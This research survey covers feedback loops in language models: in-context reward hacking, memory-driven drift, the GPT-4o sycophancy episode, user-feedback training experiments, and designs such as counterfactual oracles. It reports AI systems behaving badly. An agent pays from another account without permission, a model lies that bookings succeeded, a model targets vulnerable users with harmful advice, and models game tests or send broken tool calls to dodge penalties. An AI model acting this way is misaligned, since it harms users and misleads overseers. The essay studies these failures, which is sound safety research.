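The forum post *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by a co-author of the 2020 paper, proposes running the prisoner's dilemma on large language models. The test was designed for learning algorithms, which receive their goal through rewards, but a finished model needs some other way to learn what it should maximise. Stating the goal in the prompt would make failures hard to interpret. The author prefers to fine-tune the model on present rewards alone and would treat cooperation as fairly strong evidence of a dangerous system. But the model might still cooperate because it was imitating far-sighted people in its training data, or defect because it had read about the test.

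## A fixed language model that reads the results of its earlier answers

In most of the earlier loops, somebody had to retrain the predictor or choose between versions before its answers could adapt. A language model can adapt without either, because its input can include its earlier answers and their results. Suppose a shop asks a model for a post announcing a sale, counts the replies, and includes both the post and the count in its next request. The model's weights stay fixed, but the second post may differ from the first because the input is different.

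Let f be the model, x the task and hₜ the record of answers and results after t rounds. The next answer is f(x, hₜ), apart from random variation in the wording. A program then adds that answer and its result to the record, which becomes hₜ₊₁. Because f stays the same, anything learned across rounds must be in h. The claim that frozen policies are generally not agents therefore doesn't settle whether the model and its record together form one.

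### Output refinement and policy refinement

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt (2024), is an early study of such loops. Pan's *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026) reprints it with the full prompts. The study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old.

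Reward hacking means raising a measured score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, and researchers usually study it during training. Pan uses the term *in-context reward hacking* for cases where the model's weights are fixed and both the target score and some harmful side effect are higher at the end of a series of answers than at the start.

In *output refinement*, the model keeps revising its previous output. GPT-4 wrote tweets about 100 news headlines in the voices of four news organisations. After each tweet, GPT-3.5 judged whether it was more engaging than the one before, and the program based the next tweet on the winner. Over about ten rounds, engagement and toxicity rose. One series, written by GPT-3.5, began with a plain report that Liz Truss was stepping down as Britain's prime minister. Two rewrites later it had become "From Leading Lady to Lamented Loser!" An automated classifier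 scored toxicity from 0 to 1, and the averages stayed near or below 0.1, so the typical tweet became harsher but not extreme.

In *policy refinement*, the model changes its approach to a task after an error or some other observation. In one run, GPT-3.5 tried to send someone $332, but the account held too little money. It tried to add funds and got another error. It then looked up the user's other accounts and paid from one of them without permission.

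Pan tested this on 144 tasks in which another model simulated the bank, the email service and other tools. Each run contained up to three errors. The four agents, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with two prompts each, tended to break rules more severely after each additional error. Their helpfulness score also rose, but Pan calculated it as a running total, which cannot fall. The rise shows that the agents completed some tasks despite errors, but it isn't evidence that errors improved their work.

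The rise in rule-breaking is better evidence, although later parts of a run differ from earlier ones in other ways too. Pan also varied the chance that a tool request would fail. GPT-3.5 broke more rules as that chance rose from 10% to 40% and then to 70%. This suggests that the errors contributed to the rule-breaking, though extra errors may also give an agent more steps in which to break a rule.

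When Pan told GPT-4 to avoid toxic tweets, toxicity still rose, though less than without the instruction. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem either, as larger Claude 3 models increased both engagement and toxicity more than smaller ones did.

### One call and the whole series

A fresh copy of the model, given the same prompt as the tenth call, would produce the same kind of tweet. The tenth call differs from the first only in the text that the earlier rounds produced.

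This is why Pan argues that tests on a fixed dataset miss the effect. In such a test, the model answers each question once, from a list written in advance. The test could catch the harsher tweets if the list included a prompt from late in a series, but the tester would have to run the loop to get that prompt. In the tweet experiment, the rise in toxicity was statistically detectable only after several rounds. In the payment example, the agent broke no rule until after the second error.

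Pan recommends testing with more rounds, more kinds of loop and more unexpected errors. The kind of loop matters because a fix for one may not work for another. For example, a developer might stop a model from reading its own old tweets, but engagement and toxicity also rose when Pan had four agents compete, each starting from the most engaging tweet that any of them had written.

Pan acknowledges in the dissertation that the simulations are simpler than real platforms, but names xAI's chatbot Grok and OpenAI's coding agent Codex as production systems in which feedback loops later led to misaligned behaviour.

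### The prompt, the model and the surrounding program

Pan's definition of in-context reward hacking compares only the scores at the start and end of a series, so it doesn't show why they changed. A series can meet the definition even if the model doesn't respond to the results of its earlier answers.

Suppose a program collects one tweet and ten rewrites, and keeps the most engaging. Assume each tweet's engagement is an independent random draw and has a correlation of 0.5 with its harshness. On average, the best of the eleven is 1.59 standard deviations more engaging than a typical tweet and 0.79 standard deviations harsher. Selection alone raises both the target (engagement) and the side effect (harshness). If each rewrite also resembles the tweet it started from, the new tweets will drift in the same direction.

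*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar case in self-improving agents, in which an edit with no meaningful content raised the measured score. Any program that kept the higher-scoring version would have kept that edit.

The prompt can also supply the direction. In Pan's tweet experiment, every prompt after the first asked for a more engaging and more viral tweet. The model saw the winning tweet but no engagement figure, so its only sign of success was which tweet the program returned.

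In a simpler experiment, Pan repeatedly asked GPT-4 to improve 80 short texts, such as taglines, apologies and recipes, each time requesting a version that was more memorable, more sincere or healthier than the last. No audience reacted and no program selected among the versions, but the repeated requests were enough to produce later versions that three different model judges tended to prefer. One flood warning began as an ordinary evacuation order and had become a "COSMIC CRISIS ALERT" by the ninth rewrite.

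Three changes to the tweet loop would show how much the request and the selection each contribute:

| Change to the loop | If the request for "more" drives the rise | If keeping the winners drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for another tweet, not a more engaging one | Engagement stops rising | Engagement still rises |
| Return one of the two tweets at random | Engagement still rises | Engagement stops rising |
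| Always return the less engaging tweet | Engagement still rises, perhaps more slowly | Engagement falls |

Real loops probably mix the two. The model also matters, because the prompt asked for engagement and the harshness came from what the writer and the judge treated as engaging. Some of the toxicity came from the prompts, and one described its news organisation's tweets as racist and misogynistic. But Pan gave the Claude 3 models a fairly neutral persona, and their tweets still became more toxic.

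In newer systems, the boundary between the program and the model is less clear. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests frontier agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, that repeatedly edit a solution, score it and log the attempt until time runs out. The prompt encourages this cycle, but no outside program enforces it, so the agent decides when to check its score.

### Removing, reversing or shuffling the results

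In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave language models their past answers with a numerical score for each, and found that new answers improved as the record grew. They concluded that a form of reinforcement learning emerges while the model is in use. Improvement alone can't establish this, because the old answers might help without the scores. If the model does learn from the scores, false scores should mislead it.

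*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that showed a model its earlier attempts with true scores, reversed scores, random scores or no scores. The model made up to 50 attempts at each of a set of programming problems, and up to ten at tasks in a simulated science laboratory. All four prompts led to clearly better results than a prompt with no earlier attempts, and their performance curves were almost the same, though reversed scores led to slightly worse results on the programming problems.

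In a second test, Kwon and colleagues varied only the scores in the record and tried six models on 60 problems. Of the 360 combinations, 213 did no better with the record than without it. Another 133 improved, but true scores did no better than random or reversed ones. True scores were better than both in only 14. Ties counted against the true scores, so the last figure is a little low.

The models mostly imitated the attempts in their prompts. One model's programs matched an attempt the researchers had collected 16% of the time when the prompt left those attempts out, and 34% of the time when it included them. Marking every attempt as a failure lowered the share of matches only from about 31% to 27%, and telling the model to try something different barely changed it. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt made the model reproduce it 13% of the time instead of 3%.

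Two further comparisons suggest that the order of events contributed little. Attempts with their lines shuffled helped about as much as intact ones, and attempts made independently, without a loop, helped at least as much as those from a full series. Attempts at a different problem were much less useful.

An earlier study found the opposite about scores. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024), Llama and Qwen models made large gains from their own past predictions, but the gains almost disappeared when the rewards were removed or reversed. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Those models chose labels, and a guessed label is of little use without knowing whether it was right, whereas a failed program may already contain most of a solution. The label experiments also worked best when the record kept only successful predictions, which means the surrounding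 program did some of the selecting.

Detailed feedback has more influence than a bare score. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 184 programming problems and swapped the expected results of two test cases in each. After every attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed, which could be one of the altered tests. Over up to eight rounds, the share of correct programs fell for all six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's programs kept improving when the tests were unaltered, so the content of the feedback mattered.

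GPT-5 tended to change its program to satisfy whichever test it had just seen, then change it back when it saw a correct test. This is tracking, because the models could only fit their programs to the tests, not alter them.

Training affects how strongly a model follows such feedback. Chen and colleagues counted 229 cases of harmful fitting to false tests in the model Qwen3 8B, and 855 after training it to write code over several rounds. When the training included false tests, the count was 85. Kwon and colleagues tested only small and mid-range models, so larger ones might also make more use of bare scores.

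Sometimes a score changes because the judge's behavior changes. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Jane Pan and colleagues (2024) had one model both write and grade college application essays over five rounds. With GPT-3.5, the grades rose well above those of human readers, who thought the essays had got worse by the last round. But when the same model graded each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, its grades stayed close to the human ones, so the shared history must have inflated the grades. The gap between the model's grades and the human ones also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of history.

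GPT-4 showed a smaller gap than GPT-3.5, whereas Alexander Pan found that larger Claude 3 models did worse. The first study measured inflated grades and the second measured toxicity, so neither supports a general rule about model size.

None of these tasks let the model do well by changing an event it was predicting, as an oracle might. Suppose the forecaster in the medicine-shortage example were a language model whose prompt listed past forecasts, outcomes and squared errors. The dishonest forecast of 0% had an average squared error only 0.04 below that of the correct forecast of 40%. Squared errors vary so much from winter to winter that the record would have to cover more than 400 winters under each forecast before the gap reached twice its standard error. A model that knew how the public reacts to forecasts could calculate the gap within a single answer.

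An experimenter could test whether such a model uses the recorded outcomes or the recorded errors by keeping the outcomes the same and altering the errors to favour high forecasts. A model that tracks outcomes would still announce about 40%, while one that selects forecasts by their recorded errors would announce a higher number.

### Memory that outlasts a conversation

Pan's loops ended when the conversation did. Many newer agents save notes and read them again in later tasks, so one answer can influence another weeks later.

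Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent do three rounds of ordinary software repairs and write down reusable strategies. Its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did not change. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before the repairs and 54.4% with these strategies in its prompt. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

The agent's behaviour changed a lot while its weights stayed fixed, but the agent doesn't appear to have been pursuing a goal. Repairing software gave it no reason to accept harmful requests. The notes may have made every request look like another coding job. Giving the agent equally long coding advice from another source would show whether its own experience mattered.

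Other results from Shao and colleagues look more goal-directed. If a customer service agent's records show that refunds usually earned good feedback, the agent might offer refunds that nobody requested. The researchers wrote 40 cases of this kind, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and tested seven models on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the company. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often.

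Because the researchers wrote those memories themselves, the experiment shows how models use a biased record, not how often they would create one. Shao and colleagues saw similar results when they simulated the interactions that fill the memory, including one series of 100 rounds. *MemEvoBench* (2026) extends this kind of testing to seven domains and 36 types of risk, using changing memories that mix correct and misleading content. But *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) cautions that such findings don't establish how common the problem is in deployed systems. It recommends storing as little memory as possible and making it easy to review and delete.

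Replacing the model may not remove a drift that is stored as text, since the same written memories changed the behaviour of several different models. To measure how much the memory contributes, developers could give one agent the same requests once with an empty memory, once with its memory frozen at an early date, and once with its fully up-to-date memory. If its behaviour changed only with the up-to-date memory, the cause would be in the later notes, and deleting them should reverse the change.

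## A chat assistant retrained on its users' reactions

When users' reactions go into training, any drift ends up in the model's weights instead of in notes that someone can delete, so the developer has to retrain the model or restore an older version to undo it. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an older version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, days after an update had made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or about to do something rash.

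In this loop, users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a training run makes the kinds of answers they like more common, and company staff decide which version to release.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two accounts, explains that the company trains such updates by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that score the model's answers on things such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and also included changes to memory and fresher data.

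Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how two such changes could still do harm together. Suppose the main reward signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. One change raises their share to 30%, and the frank answer still leads, by 0.71 to 0.69. A second raises it to 40%, and the flattering answer leads, by 0.72 to 0.68.

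Staff also had several versions to choose from. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests with a small share of users, people preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

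OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model without real users, also generally looked good, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. The company released HH anyway because trial users liked it.

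The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

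OpenAI also promised to change how it approves releases. Problems with a model's behaviour or personality can now block a release even when A/B tests look good, and the release tests will cover sycophancy. The company will give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates, and some users may opt in to try new versions early.

### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI was sure about what it had done, but much less sure about why the model had changed:

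| Statement | How firmly OpenAI made it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on user ratings | As fact |
| No release test tracked sycophancy | As fact |
| Each of the changes contributed | "May have", in an early assessment |
| Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
| User ratings amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

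To establish the cause, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical versions with and without the new signal, and it published no such comparison. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that internal teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but did not say how the teams tested this.

The restored version was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about "the last couple of" updates, which included it. If the new signal arrived only with HH, it can't explain the restored version's sycophancy. But OpenAI's first account describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of its training, so earlier versions may have learned from them in some other way.

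Evidence from another company makes the ratings a plausible cause. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to act against their own values. In data from users who had submitted feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Training on such ratings would reward some answers that a developer wants to avoid.

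According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers. For example, 10% of all its answers might flatter the user, while 25% of its highest-scoring answers do. Because the condition depends on the highest-scoring answers, it can hold even if flattering answers score worse on average.

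But a habit can also grow in training without a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly retrained the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the chat model copied and amplified the style of earlier turns in the conversation, though the remaining text may also have carried traces of that style. A rise in flattery after a company adds user ratings is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the ratings caused it.

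### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already run a controlled version of this loop. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The current model talks to simulated users, each with a new situation.
2. Another language model plays the user and rates the answers from 1 to 10.
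3. The top sixteenth of conversations by rating count as thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes the model more likely to answer as it did in the thumbs-up conversations and less likely to answer as it did in the thumbs-down ones.

Harmful behaviour became common within a few rounds. In a therapy-like setting, users wanted approval for habits such as gambling, theft or drug use, and the model learned to encourage these habits. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme. A booking assistant whose tool always failed learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and gave honest reports of it low ratings. Problem behaviour also rose sharply in models from another family, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

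For the most part, the model only had to find answers that its users already liked. But in one setting, where users asked for advice, it could get higher ratings by changing what they did. These users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as online gambling, and those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings in the same conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. It was raising its score by changing events outside the conversation, much as an oracle could by announcing a share price of 120. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to turn out well so reliably.

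### When few users are vulnerable

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. Those users' profiles contained hints that they would do so, such as a tendency to trust the chatbot too much. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement and continued to give the other users appropriate advice.

This result is less surprising given that the model can tell vulnerable users from others. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a harmful answer gains *a* points with a vulnerable user and loses *b* points with anyone else. If the model had to treat everybody alike, harmful answers would raise its average score only if 0.02*a* were greater than 0.98*b*, so the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. A model that can tell the users apart avoids the loss, so encouraging the vulnerable users raises its average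 score however small the gain.

The hint that a user is vulnerable can be arbitrary. In one version, half the users were vulnerable, and the profiles differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use the colour faster than it learned to use profiles that described vulnerable users as gullible. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by their replies. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. If vulnerable users were rarer, harmful answers to the others would draw more bad reactions overall, so the model would probably give fewer harmful answers in a more realistic population.

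Nobody knows how many real users would reward harmful advice in this way. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations, but a vulnerable person may still dislike bad advice. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that targeting faded as the vulnerable group shrank.

### Remedies that partly worked

One remedy was to mix standard safety examples into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests might have concluded that the remedy had worked.

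The tests often missed the problem even without that remedy. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, but such a test could also miss a model that flatters only certain people.

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four variants was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded. The model instead began to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed much of this subtler behaviour, so training continued to reward it.

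In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. A filter can therefore classify most conversations correctly and still fail to control what the model learns.

### Training on real reactions

Simulated users are only as realistic as the model that plays them. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, gives this as a reason to train on real interactions instead. Studies of real products can't expose people to the harms in the therapy experiment, but they show which habits real users' reactions encourage in a model.

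In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages from Meta's general chatbot would get a heart reaction from users. Users leave a heart on only about one message in a thousand. The researchers then trained three chatbots, each giving the prediction a different weight, and randomly assigned users to them.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
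|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbots became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot with the heaviest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye at every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. The goodbyes came from the old data, in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often leave one as a pleasant conversation ends.

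If messages with "bye" continued to get hearts at twice the average rate, the extra goodbyes would account for only about two percentage points of the 28% increase. The training run maximised the output of a predictor fitted to earlier conversations, so it could increase goodbyes whether or not users rewarded the repeated ones. A goodbye was a sign that a conversation had gone well, but the predictor scored it as something that made users happy.

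Nie and colleagues found similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, and seldom gave them for an early clarifying question, even if it led to a better answer. The researchers therefore used predicted ratings only to help choose good answers as training examples, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

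The project shows how repeated selection works in a real product. The developers explicitly aimed to increase engagement and produced 15 versions over 15 months. After the public launch in July 2024, they compared each new version with the current one in a week-long A/B test. Seven of the eight versions tested increased both the share of time periods in which people used the product and how much active users did with it.

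Version 12 was the failure. A reward model based on user traffic scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Engagement among active users then fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had risen sharply. The team decided to keep such preference rates below 65% in future, and engagement rose again with later versions.

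Recent conversations were more useful for training than old ones. Starting from the same model, Nie and colleagues trained one version on prompts from the latest model's users and another on prompts from earlier models' users. The first led to 10.6% more engagement among active users, which gives companies a reason to keep the loop short. Cursor releases a new version every five hours, so a programmer could use several in a day, each trained partly on reactions to its predecessor.

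Models learn different habits when success is measured differently. According to a summary by daily.dev, a site for software developers, Cursor's model learned to ask needless clarifying questions because this postponed edits that might have earned a bad score. Thumbs-up ratings at Meta discouraged such questions. Cursor's model also learned to send broken commands to its tools to avoid negative rewards. Even so, the training led users to keep the model's edits 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

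Written reactions aren't necessarily a better guide. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on users' replies to earlier answers, such as requests for clarification. This improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

### Who steers?

A user rates an answer only after reading it, so the model would have to anticipate the rating to steer towards it within a single answer. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this by asking a trained model to write out its motives before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though in one case it also mentioned keeping the user coming back. But their prompt included repeated requests for deeper motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer.

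The experiment with favourite colours suggests a simpler explanation. The trained model had a stored rule that linked red to one kind of answer. If users who liked red began to give that answer negative feedback, the model would probably keep giving it to new users until the next training round, though the researchers didn't test whether it would adjust within a conversation.

Over successive retrainings, the training process steers towards users' approval. Each answer causes its rating, and reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely because its rating was high. If users began to rate flattery lower, the next retraining would make the assistant flatter them less. The watch-time predictor, by contrast, only fitted the viewing recorded in its logs.

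An assistant can steer towards approval without changing its users, by giving answers that suit their existing tastes. The published evidence on GPT-4o shows nothing beyond that. Training favours answers that change users only if the reward also covers what those users do later, as it did in the advice setting. Williams and colleagues mostly used conversations of one or two turns. They tried up to ten, but training became unstable and harm did not increase much.

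OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction might discourage flattery if people tire of it, but it could also reward answers that make users easier to satisfy months later.

The company directs the process at the time scale of selecting versions. Population-based training can favour a version for its effects without anyone intending it, but OpenAI's staff knew that HH brought people back more often and chose it partly for that reason. They weren't trying to make the model flatter people, and they withdrew it when they saw the reaction. Choosing among a handful of versions also can't have created the flattery, because HH already flattered people when the A/B tests began.

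Selection among models can still favor influence that training did not reward. Li points out that a model can improve its result in an A/B test by suggesting easier follow-up tasks. HH tended to encourage further conversation. If this brought people back, it would have improved the return rate that staff were watching, even if training did not reward return visits.

Users can also influence which versions survive. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some people felt they had lost a friend. Their protests kept the old model available for a time, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire it on 13 February 2026, when only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. A model is harder to withdraw when people are attached to it, whether or not anyone trained it to encourage attachment. The company's aims also persist from one version to the next.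 According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

The GPT-4o episode covers at most one pass through the loop. OpenAI withdrew HH within days and did not mention, in either of its accounts, a later model trained on ratings of HH's answers. It also introduced several changes at once and published no breakdown of how the model treated different kinds of user. Williams and colleagues, by contrast, could repeat the training, vary the share of vulnerable users and compare the answers each group received. HH was easy to catch because many ordinary users noticed its flattery. A version that misled only 2% of users could have done just as well in the A/B tests and drawn far fewer complaints.

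## A predictor trained so that its effects never select it

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o after people had used it. Some researchers want to prevent such feedback loops in advance by designing training so that an answer's effects never influence which answers are selected. One design scores an oracle only on answers that nobody reads. A more recent one, Scientist AI, releases its answers but keeps their effects out of training.

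### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke call their design a *counterfactual oracle*. After the oracle answers a question, whether anyone will see the answer is determined at random. Usually the operators switch the oracle off, give it a reward of zero and then read the answer. Occasionally they hide the answer (an "erasure"), and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. The oracle does best by stating what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer. Manipulative wording can't raise its score, because nobody reads the answers that are scored.

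In the medicine example, the true probability of a shortage was 20% plus half the announced probability. If silence has the same effect as announcing 0%, the counterfactual oracle announces 20%, and the probability then rises to 30%. The oracle has given the correct probability for a world without the forecast, which is 10 percentage points below the actual probability.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this error with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast stayed hidden, the companies earned between 0 and 25. When investors read it, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero only on hidden forecasts. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the network forecasts 6 and the company earns 7.8. The only forecast that would come true is 10.5.

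Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such answers describe the wrong world, since anyone who asks a question expects to read the answer. Such answers may still be useful as warnings, though. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating forecasts. It also proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the world model the oracle plans with, so operators never have to hide a real answer.

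The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the original design as a random draw, made after the oracle answers, that decides which questions become training data. If the oracle can't predict the draw, it can't behave differently in training and in use. But this slows learning. If the draw picks one question in a hundred, the oracle learns nothing from the other 99.

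The lottery also has to remove every trace of the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer. In the forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect operators to do this because they will want an answer to every question. They also imagine two companies whose counterfactual oracles both forecast semiconductor prices, so that each oracle has to account for the other's influence while ignoring its own.

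In the medicine example, suppose the public reacts to whichever forecast it has read, and oracle B has announced 20%. When oracle A's answer stays hidden, the probability of a shortage is 30%, so A learns to announce 30%. B then learns to announce 35%, and both approach 40%. Neither oracle has ever received a score for an answer that somebody read, yet together they repeat the series that ordinary retraining produced. A single oracle could do the same if people still remembered its last published answer when the next one stayed hidden. The series is still tracking, since it ends at the correct forecast, but hiding an answer removes only that answer's own effect.

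### A fixed dataset and answers treated as interventions

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind the Scientist AI Predictor. The Predictor learns from a dataset that stays the same throughout a training run. It is trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is calculated by giving a prior probability to each causal model that might describe the world, then reweighting the models by how well they explain the data. Most human writing enters the dataset as a record that somebody said something, so training puts less pressure on the Predictor to copy people's goals along with their sentences.

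The Predictor treats its own released answers as interventions, meaning events set from outside the model. The surrounding software, called the Scaffold, can query it for the probability of a medicine shortage after each possible announcement. The Scaffold then looks for an announcement that would still be correct after its release, which here is again 40%. The system therefore describes the world in which people read the answer, unlike a counterfactual oracle. As a guardrail, the Scaffold withholds any answer that the Predictor predicts would raise the risk of a specified harm too far above what it would be if no answer were released.

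The safety argument depends on Requirement 3.36, a rule about training. The training objective, the updates and the choice among saved versions must not reward or select a Predictor for the consequences of releasing its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired. Training that follows this rule is *consequence-invariant*. The Predictor may still learn about consequences. For example, training can penalise it for misjudging how an announcement of 100% would affect pharmacies, but can't reward it for emptying or filling their shelves.

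Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition based on relabelling possible futures. A permitted relabelling leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. For example, it might swap heads and tails in next year's toss of a fair coin, along with everything that follows from each outcome. Training is invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabelled version identically. An objective with a bonus for answers that lead to heads would fail, because the relabelled version's answers lead to tails and earn no bonus.

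They prove that the Bayesian posterior gives the same answers under every permitted relabelling. They don't require this of a partly trained Predictor, because ordinary asymmetric errors would break the symmetry. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the idea without mathematics, saying that a goal-directed system breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing.

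### Correct forecasts that move a random walk

An example in the paper shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and repeatedly moves one step left or right. Before each step, the system announces the probability that the marker will move right. If the announced probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, the true probability equals it, so every announcement in that range is correct.

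Suppose the system announces 3/4 whenever the marker is below 5, 1/4 whenever it is above 5, and 1/2 at 5 itself. Below 5, the marker rises by an average of 1/2 per step (3/4 − 1/4), so it takes ten steps on average to get from 0 to 5. After that, it spends about 78% of its time at 4, 5 or 6. An auditor who checked the forecasts against the marker's steps would find nothing wrong with the forecasts.

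The invariance does exclude this rule. Flipping every future step, together with the announced probabilities, turns each path into its mirror image around 0 and leaves the prior unchanged. An invariant Predictor's announced probabilities at mirrored positions, such as −3 and 3, must therefore add up to 1.

| Rule for announcements | Announced at −3 | Announced at 3 | Allowed? | Where the marker goes |
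|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes | Wanders |
| Pull towards 5 | 3/4 | 3/4 | No | Stays near 5 |
| Pull towards 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | Yes | Stays near 0 |
| Pull towards 5 from the right of 0 and towards −5 from the left | 1/4 | 3/4 | Yes | To 5 or −5, with equal chance |

As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, the mirror gives no protection against steering towards a target that it leaves in place, so a rule that always returns the marker to 0 passes. Other symmetries can remove this exception. In a second version of the example, the positions form a ring, and chance moves the marker to a random position after the Predictor's release. Rotating the ring is then a permitted relabelling, so an invariant Predictor has to announce the same probability everywhere. It could keep pushing the marker around the ring but couldn't bring it to a chosen spot. The amount of protection in a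 real case depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the Predictor's questions can express them, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse.

The result also depends on the prior, which the example assumes makes all possible announcements equally probable. If the prior instead put all its weight on the rule that leads to 5, that rule would also be the posterior and would count as invariant.

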